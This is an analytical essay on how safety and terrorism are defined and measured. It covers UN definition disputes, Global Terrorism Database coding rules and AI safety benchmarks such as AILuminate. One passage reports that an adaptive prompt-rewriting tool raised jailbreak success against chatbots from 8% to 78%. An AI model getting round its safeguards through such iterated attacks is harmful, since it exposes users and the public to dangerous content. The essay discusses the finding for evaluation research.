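# Evaluating progress toward safety when "safety" has no agreed definition

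## What is disputed about safety and terrorism, and why evaluation suffers

Evaluating progress toward safety means finding out whether a country, a hospital or a kind of machine exposes people to less harm than it used to. Governments do this when they review a counter-terrorism strategy, hospitals when they count injuries to patients, and regulators when they decide whether a reactor may keep running. More recently, developers and government institutes have begun doing it for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These evaluations usually end in a comparison, such as whether a country is safer from terrorism than it was last year or whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

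People can accept the same data and still give opposite answers to both questions, because they mean different things by "safe" or "terrorism". Members of the United Nations have negotiated over a general definition of terrorism since the 1990s and have not adopted one. The disagreement over AI safety is newer and messier. In both cases, it helps to know at which stage of an evaluation the disagreement arises.

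### From a word to a score

The political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, worked out a scheme for locating it. Many of their examples come from research on democracy, which scholars measure constantly and define in many ways. They divide the path from a word to a number into four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
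2. The systematized concept is the specific formulation that one researcher or group adopts, usually as an explicit definition. Its plainer name from here on is the working definition: the one explicit meaning an evaluator adopts for a stated purpose, without claiming that everyone accepts it.
3. Indicators are observable things, such as test scores or counts of attacks, that the evaluator takes as signs of the thing defined.
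4. Scores are the results for particular cases, whether numbers or categories.

Take an invented country with excellent records of political violence, which nobody questions.

| Incidents | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Armed groups attack civilians | 28 | 22 |
| Armed groups attack soldiers or barracks | 12 | 22 |
| State forces attack civilians | 1 | 9 |

An interior minister who defines terrorism as violence by armed groups against civilians reports a fall from 28 attacks to 22, or about a fifth. A defence analyst who counts armed groups' attacks on any target reports a rise from 40 to 44. A human rights lawyer who defines terrorism as political violence against civilians, whoever commits it, reports a rise from 29 to 31. All three counts are correct. They differ because each person drew a different working definition from the same background concept, so counting more carefully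 would not resolve the disagreement.

Adcock and Collier illustrate the separation with Mexico before its long-dominant party lost the presidency in 2000. Suppose an index gives the country 5 out of 10 for democracy and a reader objects. The reader may think that the indicator captures the index's own definition badly, or that the definition leaves out something that belongs to democracy. Adcock and Collier treat only the first complaint as a matter of measurement validity. The second is legitimate too, but they want people to argue it on its own terms, for a practical reason. Anyone who checks a score against a background concept with several competing meanings may get a different verdict for each meaning.

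Scholars can also work back up the levels, using scores to revise a definition. Some elected governments in Central and South America received high democracy scores even though their armies controlled whole areas of policy. These scores looked wrong, so some scholars added to the definition of democracy a requirement that the elected government have, to a reasonable degree, the power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it keeps the basic definition.

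For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt the same four levels. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then defines demeaning text and lists linguistic patterns that mark it, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators count these patterns in a model's outputs, and the counts add up to a score. If the list omits common slurs, adding them can raise the score even though the model has not changed. Wallach and colleagues argue for settling the definition separately partly because this lets more people take part, including members of the groups concerned, who would struggle to critique a classifier or a scoring rule.

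Test designers often skip this stage. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite a systematic review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. More than half rested on a contested definition or none at all. That figure covers benchmarks of every kind, so it doesn't show the rate for safety tests alone. Still, it means that an evaluator who uses an existing test may have to infer its working definition from the test items.

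### Why people disagree about a word

Disagreements over "safe" and "terrorist" have at least four sources, and they call for different treatment.

One problem is that the word "terrorism" is vague. On nearly any definition, bombing a commuter train is terrorism and spraying a slogan on a wall is not, but the word alone doesn't settle whether arson at an empty office counts. AI developers use similarly vague terms. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that developers promise their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying what a catastrophe is. Some outcomes would clearly break that promise and others clearly would not, but many fall in between. The evaluator can draw a line, publish it, and check whether moving it a little changes the result.

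Ambiguity is a different problem, in which people use one word for two things. In cybersecurity, as Khlaaf and West point out, a red-teaming exercise stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its defenders notice and respond. In AI, red-teaming has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. Two specialists could disagree about whether a company has "red-teamed" its product and both be right. If ambiguity is the only problem, they can settle the disagreement by recognising the two meanings and giving each its own name.

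Sometimes the dispute does not stop, because the word carries praise or blame and people are competing over who may use it. *Essentially Contested Concepts*, by the philosopher Gallie (1956), gives the classic account of such cases. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes". To show how that could happen without anyone being confused, he invented a sport rather like skittles, with no points or referees. A team becomes "the champions" when people judge that it plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and try to convert everyone else.

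Gallie lists five conditions for an essentially contested concept:

- The concept must appraise something, by crediting it as a valued achievement.
- The achievement must have several parts.
- People must be able to rank those parts in different orders without contradicting themselves.
- The achievement must be open to revision as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can predict.
- Each party must know that others contest its use of the word, and must have some appreciation of their criteria.

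"Safety" fits this list fairly well. It is a term of approval with several parts (freedom from accidents, from crime, from unfair treatment, from catastrophe), which people rank differently. "Terrorism" is a term of disapproval, unlike Gallie's examples, but later commentators have allowed contested concepts to express either approval or disapproval.

Gallie considers the objection that such disputes are only long-lasting confusion. In his bowling example, the supporters may be deluded in thinking that all the teams play the same game. If one team aims to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, both aims are good and nobody needs to fight over a title. Gallie concedes that his five conditions cannot exclude this possibility, so he adds two more. First, the rival uses must descend from an exemplar, an original model or tradition whose authority every party acknowledges. Second, it must be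 at least plausible that competition among the parties develops the exemplar's achievement further than it would have developed otherwise. He admits that these conditions are demanding and that competition can also wreck the activity it was supposed to improve.

"AI safety" fits Gallie's exemplar condition poorly. Some people who use the term take nuclear power and aviation as their model, while others start from arguments, prominent since the mid-2000s, about machines far more intelligent than people. If these uses have no common exemplar, part of the dispute may be the confusion that Gallie's critic suspected, which separate names would clear up. Nearly everyone recognises some attacks as clear cases of "terrorism", though a shared list of atrocities is not quite the living tradition Gallie had in mind.

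A rough way to tell whether a dispute is about words or values is to have each party stop using the disputed word and say which harms it wants to prevent, to whom, and what it would give up to prevent them. If the parties then agree, the dispute was verbal, but if they still disagree about what should be funded, banned or punished, it is about values. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, whose work Khlaaf and West recount, compared an accident that disables one person for a year with one that disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause the same number of days of disability, yet on what Starr called an individual scale of value, the single long injury is worse for society. Someone who simply adds up the days will disagree, and more data will not settle which of them is right.

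Finally, negotiators sometimes leave a word undefined on purpose so that everyone can sign. In September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373. It requires every state to make terrorist acts serious crimes under its own law, but it does not define terrorism. Governments could agree quickly because each could use its own definition. An evaluator who adds up terrorism convictions across countries is therefore combining different offences, and studying the resolution more closely will not reveal a common meaning.

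In practice, ambiguity, vagueness and disagreement about values occur together. Gallie remarks in a footnote that an essentially contested concept is liable to be ambiguous at first and remains vague. So an evaluator may resolve an ambiguity, set a cutoff for a vague term, and still find that people disagree about values.

### The deadlock at the United Nations

The closest the UN has come to a general definition is a draft comprehensive convention on international terrorism. India proposed it in 1996, and a General Assembly committee took up a revised text in 2000. The draft's core definition, which is not especially controversial, covers anyone who unlawfully and intentionally causes death, serious injury or serious damage to property in order to intimidate a population or to compel a government or an international organisation to act or refrain from acting. Negotiations stalled over whom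 to exempt.

One dispute is over whether terrorism should include state violence. The draft treaty leaves the conduct of a state's armed forces to international humanitarian law in war, which governs how parties fight, and to other international rules in peacetime. Supporters say that states already answer to these rules, so a terrorism treaty should cover everybody else. Opponents reply that bombing a market would then be terrorism if a militant did it, but never if an air force did, however deliberate the attack. Both sides can be precise about what they mean and still disagree about whether terrorism should be defined by the act or by who commits it.

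National liberation is another point of dispute. In 2002 members of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference proposed a small change to the clause on armed conflict, so that it would exempt the activities of the "parties", including in situations of foreign occupation, rather than those of "armed forces". Under that wording, a movement fighting an occupying army would fall outside the convention, and only the law of war would apply to it. Massacring civilians would still be a war crime but not terrorism under the treaty, and governments that face such movements wanted a treaty precisely so that it would count as terrorism. The Israeli-Palestinian conflict and Kashmir motivated much of the argument.

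States also disagree about which targets make an attack terrorism. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed a definition based on intent to kill or seriously harm "civilians or non-combatants". This gives a clear answer for the commuter train, but not for the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer that suicide bombers attacked while it was refuelling in Aden in October 2000, killing 17 sailors. Many people call that attack terrorism. It would not qualify under a definition limited to civilians, and under the panel's wording the answer depends on whether sailors in harbour count as non-combatants, which is also disputed. At their 2005 summit, world leaders condemned terrorism in all its forms, whoever commits it and for whatever purpose, but did not define it.

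Most of this dispute is about values and state interests, and the parties understand one another very well, much as Gallie's fifth condition requires. Their disagreements, such as whether to count the barracks attacks and the state's killings, also correspond almost row by row to the invented country's table. If the armed groups there are fighting a foreign occupier, the liberation exemption could remove their attacks from the total. Governments have still cooperated, partly through UN treaties on specific acts such as hijacking and hostage-taking, which need no general definition of terrorism.

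### What people mean by AI safety

No such negotiation has taken place over "AI safety", so its meanings have to come from usage. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin with the simplest account, which they call the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They find something close to this in many places, including an influential 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues and the US AI Safety Institute's description of its mission.

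The account is broad enough to include work on biased decisions, privacy breaches, misinformation, bioterrorism and systems that escape human control, but it excludes some topics. Whether a company may legitimately hold so much power is not naturally a question about harm, and neither is whether people should, as a matter of principle, receive an explanation of decisions about them. The account also excludes research on how AI might improve human lives.

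Harding and Kirk-Giannini then identify two habits in the field that fit poorly with the Safety Conception. One is that many researchers and organisations restrict AI safety, explicitly or implicitly, to catastrophic risks from future systems, which makes research on bias or privacy marginal. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, describe the AI safety problem as a threat to humanity's survival or control of its own future. The Wikipedia article on AI safety defines the field more broadly, by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks.

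The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in built systems, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce them. This adds nothing to the Safety Conception if it means only that engineers and AI researchers both want to prevent harm. If it means that work counts as AI safety only when it applies engineering methods, it excludes philosophical arguments about the goals of advanced systems and policy proposals such as licensing developers according to the computing power they use in training, though both are plainly attempts to reduce harm.

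The paper describes this mismatch using a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are applying, while its operative concept is the one that actually determines how they sort cases. Many AI safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if they heard it, and in that sense it is close to their manifest concept. But when they treat a paper on algorithmic discrimination as outside their field, they are using a narrower operative concept.

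Evaluators can use this distinction by treating a mission statement as evidence about the manifest concept and a list of tests as evidence about the operative one. Suppose a developer defines safety as preventing harm from its models, but publishes results only on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Those results support its claim that the new model is "safer" in those two areas, but not for the other harms its definition covers.

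Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should adopt the broad conception. They say a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help reduce harm, whereas a narrow concept can do harm indirectly by steering money and seats at policy discussions away from useful work. This is a reasonable argument about a research field, but applying it to the evaluation of models requires some care. Their evidence for the narrow usage is a set of quotations and self-descriptions, which show that the usage exists but not how common it is. Knowing which harms belong to the subject also does not determine how to weigh them. If this year's model writes far less demeaning text than last year's but gives somewhat better help to a person trying to culture a pathogen, it is less safe on the catastrophic view. On the Safety Conception both changes count,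 and the evaluator still has to decide how far one offsets the other, or decline to decide.

### Tolerable risk, and the line between safety and security

Engineers have a standard answer to what safety is. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards, defines it, in the wording that Khlaaf and West quote, as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This is a modest definition, because it accepts that some risk remains in a safe product. It also contains a judgement that no instrument can make. Two people may agree on exactly how often a machine will injure somebody and still disagree about whether it is safe, because one of them tolerates that rate and the other does not. (How regulators put figures on tolerable risk is a matter for the verdict, much later in the work.)

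Whether a system is safe is a separate question from whether it has become safer. Its risk can halve every year and still be too high. The system can also become safe with no change in risk, if the people entitled to decide raise the level they will tolerate. A report that a product "is now safe" may mean that the risk fell or that the tolerated level rose, and the reader needs to know which.

Khlaaf and West use the engineering meaning of "safety" to criticize how AI developers use the word. They argue that the industry has come to use it to mean "alignment", the effort to make systems pursue the aims people intend, or tests of what a model can do. Neither shows which hazards arise when a particular system runs in a particular place. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than "a vehicle" in general. By their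 argument, the question "is this model safe?" is incomplete unless it specifies what the model is for and where it will run.

This position is mostly compatible with that of Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject engineering as the boundary of the field. They ask which research counts as safety research, while Khlaaf and West ask what would justify a claim that a deployed system is safe. One could count a philosopher's essay as safety research without accepting it as evidence that a targeting system works. The main conflict is over general tests of dangerous capability. Khlaaf and West, who write mainly about military uses, think these tests are a poor substitute for assessing a system in its setting. Their argument is strong for a weapon or a power station, where the setting is known, but harder to apply to a chatbot that anyone may use for almost anything, since its developer cannot list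 the settings in advance.

Safety is also easily confused with security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose to distinguish them by intention. Safety is a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A driverless car may be safe in ordinary traffic and still be vulnerable to hackers. They illustrate the distinction with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption, but it doesn't protect against a person who alters the message and recomputes the checksum to match. Stopping that person takes a different tool, a secret key.

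Safety and security failures are harder to tell apart when people misuse a working system. Lin and colleagues would class bad medical advice that a chatbot gives to a trusting user as a safety failure, and malicious code that an attacker extracts by tricking the system past its filters as a security failure. But someone who asks for malicious code and gets it means harm without having attacked the system. Suppose that counts as a safety failure, and the developer then improves the filters so that getting the code takes a trick. Some people may learn the trick, and their incidents would now count as security failures. The number of safety failures would then fall by more than the total number of incidents. The *International AI Safety Report*, a multinational assessment of the risks, avoids this problem by using "safety" broadly enough to include preventing malicious use.

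In 2025 the British and US governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that does not mention security either. By then some politicians preferred to speak against "safety". Khlaaf and West quote US Vice President J. D. Vance, who said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as "reliable power plants". They answer that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable.

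Lin and colleagues propose defining "security" as the protection of an AI system from attackers, whereas the British government used the word chiefly to mean protecting the public from people who use AI as a weapon. Someone comparing the institute's work before and after February 2025 should therefore check what it tested rather than rely on its name. Under its old name, it had already tested models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. If those tests stayed the same, their results can still be compared across the name change. If other subjects were dropped from the programme, later results cover less of safety in the broad sense, and a reader who sees only a row of good results would not know it.

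### When a dispute matters to an evaluation

An evaluator cannot settle all of these disputes before starting work, and does not need to. A dispute over a definition matters to an evaluation when it changes how a case is classified, the direction of a trend, or what somebody decides. Evaluators can test for this by applying the rival definitions to the same data and comparing the results.

The attack on the *Cole* counts as terrorism under a broad definition but not under one limited to civilian targets. That difference is decisive in a study of that attack or of attacks on naval vessels. In a count of several thousand attacks over twenty years, it may change the total by one and leave the trend unchanged.

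The invented country has the more serious problem, because terrorism there fell under the minister's definition but rose under the other two. The claim "Terrorism fell by a fifth" therefore depends on the definition as much as on what happened in the country, and anyone who publishes it without the definition misleads the reader. If the figures in every row of the table had fallen, the minister, the analyst and the lawyer could have agreed that things had improved, even while disagreeing about what counts as terrorism.

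Evaluators need to check separately whether a disagreement affects the decision, because decisions do not always follow the trend. Two reviewers might disagree about whether a new AI model counts as "safe", with one using the engineers' definition and the other thinking only of catastrophe, yet both would release it with the same restrictions. They might instead agree on every test result and on the direction of change, but one would release the model because they find the remaining risk tolerable, while the other would hold it back because they do not.

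## How to proceed without an agreed definition

Rival definitions are easier to apply to the same data once the evaluator has broken each one into its separate conditions. Two definitions that look quite different may agree on nearly every condition and differ on one, and knowing which one saves time.

### Splitting definitions into attributes

John Wigle (2010) published a table in *Perspectives on Terrorism* that compares seven official definitions of terrorism on twelve attributes, such as whether the act is premeditated, threatens life or targets noncombatants. Wigle headed the team behind the Worldwide Incidents Tracking System, then the US government's database of terrorist attacks.

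To make such a table, the evaluator copies the exact wording of each definition, turns every condition into a yes-or-no question, and answers each question for every definition. The table below answers six questions, adapted from Wigle's attributes, for three of the texts he used. One is the statute that requires the US State Department's annual terrorism report. Another is UN Security Council Resolution 1566 of 2004, which describes terrorist acts, though the UN still has no general definition of terrorism. The last is a US federal regulation on the FBI's duties.

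| Does the wording require that... | State Department statute | Resolution 1566 | FBI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the act breaks the law? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the act endangers people, not only property? | No | Yes | No |
| the target is a noncombatant? | Yes | No | No |
| the attacker is a subnational group or clandestine agent? | Yes | No | No |
| the attacker aims to frighten or coerce? | No | Yes | Yes |
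| the motive is political? | Yes | No | Political or social |

The evaluator can then check hard cases against the conditions in the table. Whether the bombing of the USS *Cole* qualifies under the statute depends on the disputed status of the sailors, a condition the other two texts don't have (row three). If activists burn down an empty office to intimidate the people who work there, the arson can qualify under the regulation but not under the resolution, which requires an intent to kill or seriously injure, or the taking of hostages (row two).

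Choosing the rows requires judgement. One of Wigle's attributes combines political motive with the aim of coercing a population or government, although the statute requires only the motive and the resolution only the aim. Merging two conditions this way may hide the disagreement the table was supposed to expose, so it is better to start with too many rows and delete those that never change an answer.

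The same exercise works for "safe AI model". One column below uses the meaning from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Its testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts that ask for dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable content, and count the replies that break a written policy. The other two columns use meanings from the dispute over AI safety. One restricts safety to catastrophes, and the other is the engineers' "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

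| Question | AILuminate | Catastrophe only | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose harm? | Users, other people, and animals | Humanity, or very large numbers of people | Anyone exposed to the system where it runs |
| How severe? | From financial advice without a disclaimer to nuclear weapons | Catastrophic | Any severity, if the risk is not tolerable |
| Accident or misuse? | Requests from malicious or vulnerable users | Both | Accidents and foreseeable misuse |
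| Model alone, or with safeguards? | Either | Usage varies | The whole system in its setting |

People often forget the last row. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, notes that testers can apply the benchmark to a bare model or to a system with moderation filters around it. If a developer adds a better filter to last year's unchanged model, the system becomes safer but the model doesn't. The system's safety is the useful measure for a chatbot that people reach only through the developer's website. The model's safety matters more if anyone can download the model and run it without the filter. MLCommons addresses a related problem by requiring a developer that adds new standing instructions to a tested system to present the altered system as untested.

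Once a table of attributes has exposed disagreements, the evaluator can proceed in at least five ways.

### Adopting one working definition

The simplest approach is to choose one definition, print it beside the results, and apply it to every case. US terrorism statistics have long worked this way. The Jewish Virtual Library's copy of the State Department's statistical annex for 2020 gives the statute's definition, under which terrorism is "premeditated, politically motivated violence" that subnational groups or clandestine agents carry out against noncombatants.

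Wigle's team used a computer program, rather than analysts' judgment, to apply that definition. Analysts recorded the parts of each attack (the kind of event, the weapons, the victims, the buildings), and the program compared the record with the statute to classify the attack as terrorism or not. When an analyst disagreed with the result, Wigle reports, the usual cause was an error in the record, such as a soldier not marked as a combatant. In most of the remaining disagreements, he thought the program's result was correct.

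One such disagreement concerned a stampede in Baghdad in 2005. Pilgrims were crowded near a closed bridge when a rumour spread that a suicide bomber was among them. People rushed onto the bridge, the railings gave way, and nearly 1,000 died. Investigators found no perpetrator. The analysts wanted to count the deaths anyway, because terrorists had created the fear that caused the panic. The program left them out because the statute requires premeditated violence and there had been none.

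Wigle calls this the correct conclusion, and it is, but only as a reading of the statute. A researcher who wants to know how many Iraqis died as a consequence of terrorism, including the fear it causes, has good reason to count the stampede. The merit of a fixed definition is that the analysts had to argue about two specific conditions, violence and premeditation, instead of how terrible the event was.

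A one-sentence definition is rarely enough to work with, however. Wigle's team needed further rules, among others that attacks between terrorist groups and actions initiated by a state don't count. To keep analysts from labelling foreign rebels as terrorists too readily, the team also used what Wigle calls the George Washington test. The analyst imagines Washington, whom Americans regard as a legitimate rebel, carrying out the same attack, such as bombing a colonial governor's home, and asks whether that would have been terrorism. These rules were part of the working definition, so a reader who has only the statute cannot reproduce the team's results.

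A published definition can also be a poor one for its purpose. Until 2004, the US government's terrorism report covered only attacks that were both "international" and "significant". In August of that year, bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in one coordinated operation, but only one bombing counted as international, because two Israelis were on board that plane. The report also left out an attack on a Philippine ferry that killed more than 100 people, because the attackers, ship, crew and waters were all Filipino. Only about a fifth of the terrorist incidents on file that year met both criteria, and the government dropped the criteria. It had stated them openly, which made the omissions easy to find but did not justify them.

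Even when a report states its definition of safety, people who quote the result can leave the definition out. A headline can shorten "terrorism, as Title 22 defines it, fell" to "terrorism fell". An evaluator can make this less likely by naming the measure after what it counts, for example "attacks on civilians by armed groups".

### Listing specific acts or hazards

People who cannot agree on a general term can often agree on examples. UN members have worked this way on terrorism since 1963. The United Nations' *International legal instruments* lists 19 treaties, protocols and amendments, most of which deal with particular acts or targets:

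- The 1970 convention on aircraft makes it an offence for someone on board to seize a plane in flight by force or threat.
- The 1973 convention on protected persons covers murder, kidnapping and other attacks on heads of state, foreign ministers and other representatives.
- The 1979 convention on hostages covers anyone who detains a person and threatens to kill, injure or go on detaining them in order to compel a third party to act.
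- The 1997 convention on bombings covers the use of explosives and other lethal devices against public places.

Under the hijacking convention, a government that holds a suspect must either extradite them or submit the case for prosecution. Its officials need to establish that somebody seized an aircraft, which they can do without first asking whether the hijacker was a terrorist or a freedom fighter.

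A list includes only what somebody thought to put on it, and people tend to think of what has already happened. In aviation law, states followed the hijacking treaty with one on sabotage in 1971 and one on airports in 1988. They did not adopt a treaty making it a specific offence to use a civil aircraft as a weapon until 2010, nine years after the attacks on New York and Washington. This gap was smaller than it looks, because the 2001 attackers were already hijackers under the older treaty. The 2010 treaty also added cyberattacks on air navigation. The bombings convention does not cover a gunman who shoots shoppers with a rifle, because its "lethal devices" do not include ordinary firearms.

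Jerry Nockles, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that act-by-act treaties are no longer enough. Security agencies now try to disrupt plots in advance, which means sharing intelligence about money, travel and communications before anyone has committed a listed act. He thinks governments cannot cooperate that closely unless they broadly agree on what the threat is. This is plausible for intelligence work, but he gives no case in which the lack of a definition stopped an operation. The drafters of the 1999 treaty on terrorist financing faced a similar problem. A donor may pay for violence without knowing what form it will take, so the drafters added a general clause on acts intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government.

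AILuminate uses a list for AI. Its authors did not try to define a safe chatbot. They agreed on twelve hazards in three groups:

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Specialized advice; sexual content |

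For each hazard, the standard describes acceptable and unacceptable replies. A chatbot may explain what nerve gas is, for instance, but may not enable, encourage or endorse making it. The official test has 1,000 confidential prompts for each hazard. Contextual hazards are harmful in some products and harmless in others, so an evaluator can leave them out. Erotic chat, for example, may be a feature of an adult service but is unacceptable in an application for children. This flexibility is useful, but two products that both "passed AILuminate" may have passed different tests, so the report on each has to list the hazards tested.

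Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their list omits bias, environmental impact and bad medical advice. The last omission is surprising because the benchmark has a category for specialized advice. Under its standard, annotators check only whether an answer on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters contains a suitable disclaimer, and they are told not to judge accuracy. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose can therefore pass if it also tells the user to consult a doctor.

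The list also doesn't specify who makes the request. AILuminate's prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic knowledge of how to mislead a chatbot, but not experts who adapt their attack to each reply. Such experts may succeed far more often. In a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, which Ghosh and colleagues summarise, a tool that kept rewriting its prompts raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since drafted a separate benchmark for such attacks, using the same twelve hazards.

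Lists of hazards also change. The AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* records that v0.5 named thirteen hazards and tested seven. "No serious failures on any tested hazard" would have been a much weaker claim for v0.5 than it is for v1.0, so the claim should include the version number.

One response to incomplete lists is to test general properties instead of particular harms. In *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, another MLCommons project, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) propose this for agents, AI systems that take actions such as booking flights or managing stock. The ladder first tests whether an agent can do a given task, then whether it stays within its supported tasks, then whether it protects confidential information, obeys its user and copes with unusual circumstances. Resistance to attackers comes later, and consistent, helpful behaviour last. An agent that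 goes outside its supported tasks fails at that point whatever harm follows, including harm that nobody had listed. However, somebody must list the supported tasks instead, and McGregor and colleagues say that claims about reliability make no sense without such a list. To reach the top of the ladder, a system must also behave in "an ethically consistent and helpful manner", and people will disagree about that much as they disagree about "safe".

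### Recording attributes and letting users filter

An evaluator can record the facts on which the definitions differ and let readers apply their own definitions. The best-known example is the Global Terrorism Database, which records more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains it. Its full name is the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism.

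Pinkerton, a private security firm, collected the database's records up to 1997 to assess risks for American businesses. It used a single definition, counting an incident as terrorism when someone other than a state illegally used or threatened violence, relying on fear or pressure to advance a political, economic, religious or social aim. As START's *Using GTD* explains, the researchers who took over split this definition into parts and coded each part separately for every incident. Coders later did the same for the Pinkerton records.

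START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) gives the resulting inclusion rule, the rule that decides whether an event is counted. Every incident must have all three of these attributes:

- Somebody did it intentionally.
- It involved violence or an immediate threat of violence, against people or property.
- The perpetrators were subnational actors, not a state.

It must also meet at least two of three further criteria:

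1. The act aimed at a political, economic, religious or social goal. Profit alone does not qualify.
2. There is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send some other message to an audience beyond the immediate victims.
3. The act fell outside legitimate warfare, meaning outside what international humanitarian law permits, insofar as it targeted noncombatants.

Four invented incidents show how the two-out-of-three rule works. Assume that each has the three required attributes.

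| Incident | Goal | Wider audience | Outside legitimate warfare | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separatists bomb a market to make the government withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separatists ambush an army patrol and promise more attacks until the troops leave | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sect secretly murders a rival preacher and sends no message | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gang kills a guard while robbing a bank | No | No | Yes | No |

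The rule is deliberately broad. A reader who thinks terrorism means attacks on civilians can filter on the third criterion, which removes the ambush. One who thinks terrorism must address an audience can filter on the second, which removes the murdered preacher. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an outside assessment, points out that some people regard a political goal or civilian targets as essential to terrorism, and the database requires neither. Readers who count every row as a terrorist attack are therefore using a very broad definition, perhaps without noticing.

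START flags incidents as "Doubt Terrorism Proper" when they meet the rule but, according to the sources, may not be exclusively terrorism. Coders give each flagged case one of five alternative labels: insurgency or guerrilla action, another type of crime, conflict between or within groups, lack of intentionality, or state actor. The flag keeps uncertainty about a case separate from disagreement about the concept. Researchers can filter on the third criterion to apply a particular view of what terrorism is, or exclude flagged cases to remove incidents that coders found hard to classify. Coders have applied the flag routinely only to incidents after 1997, which limits its use in comparisons over long periods.

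The approach fails when nobody recorded the attribute that a reader needs. In the invented country from the previous section, the minister and the defence analyst could each get their own count from a database like this one, but the human rights lawyer could not. She counts attacks by state forces on civilians, which the third required attribute excludes. The "state actor" label doesn't help her, because it marks cases where the state's involvement is unclear.

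Filtering still requires somebody to judge, for example, whether a bomber meant to intimidate a wider audience. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an individual data collector makes that decision, supervisors review it, and hard cases go to senior staff and sometimes to an advisory board. All this is expensive, and START lost its funding for data collection partway through 2021, so the published data end in 2020.

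Wigle suggested that if analysts code a couple of dozen attributes of an event, a computer can apply many definitions of terrorism and count how many the event meets. If nine out of ten definitions class an act as terrorism, he thought, that would give a kind of "confidence level" that people broadly accept the label. The market bombing would probably score close to ten out of ten, and arson at an empty office much lower.

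The score is informative as long as readers don't treat it as a count of independent opinions. Four of the seven definitions in Wigle's table come from US law or US government bodies, so a proposition that only the US government accepted could score four out of seven. Legislators also copy one another's wording, so ten statutes may express two or three independent opinions. Reporting which definitions an event meets, along with the number, avoids most of this problem and is a first step toward formally comparing trends across definitions.

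### Comparing without defining the ideal

An evaluator may not need to define perfect safety to judge that one situation is safer than another. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the general form of this argument in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He was criticizing a tradition in political philosophy, whose leading modern figure is John Rawls, that begins by working out what perfectly just institutions would be like.

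Sen argued that such a theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real alternatives. It isn't necessary because people can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. Likewise, campaigners against slavery did not have to agree on what a perfectly just society would be. It isn't sufficient because real situations depart from an ideal in different ways, and people can know the ideal without knowing how to weigh those departures. Sen's example is a person who likes red wine best and white wine second. A mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is, but the person may well prefer the white.

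For an evaluator, this means comparing two real options, such as last year's policy and this year's, and asking which is better and why. The parties may agree on a ranking for different reasons, which is fine, or they may disagree on the ranking itself. Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute: one is the only one who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and Sen does not think reasoning must always settle who should get it. He accepts a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

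However, people still have to agree on what to compare. The mountain example works because everyone has already agreed to compare heights, but they might not agree on which mountain is better. "Safer" is much more like "better" than like "taller", since a country may have fewer bombings and more killings by police. Sen's method can rank two situations when one is better in every respect that people care about. When those respects conflict, his method leaves the pair unranked, and an evaluator whose client has to choose anyway must go back to arguing about which harms matter more.

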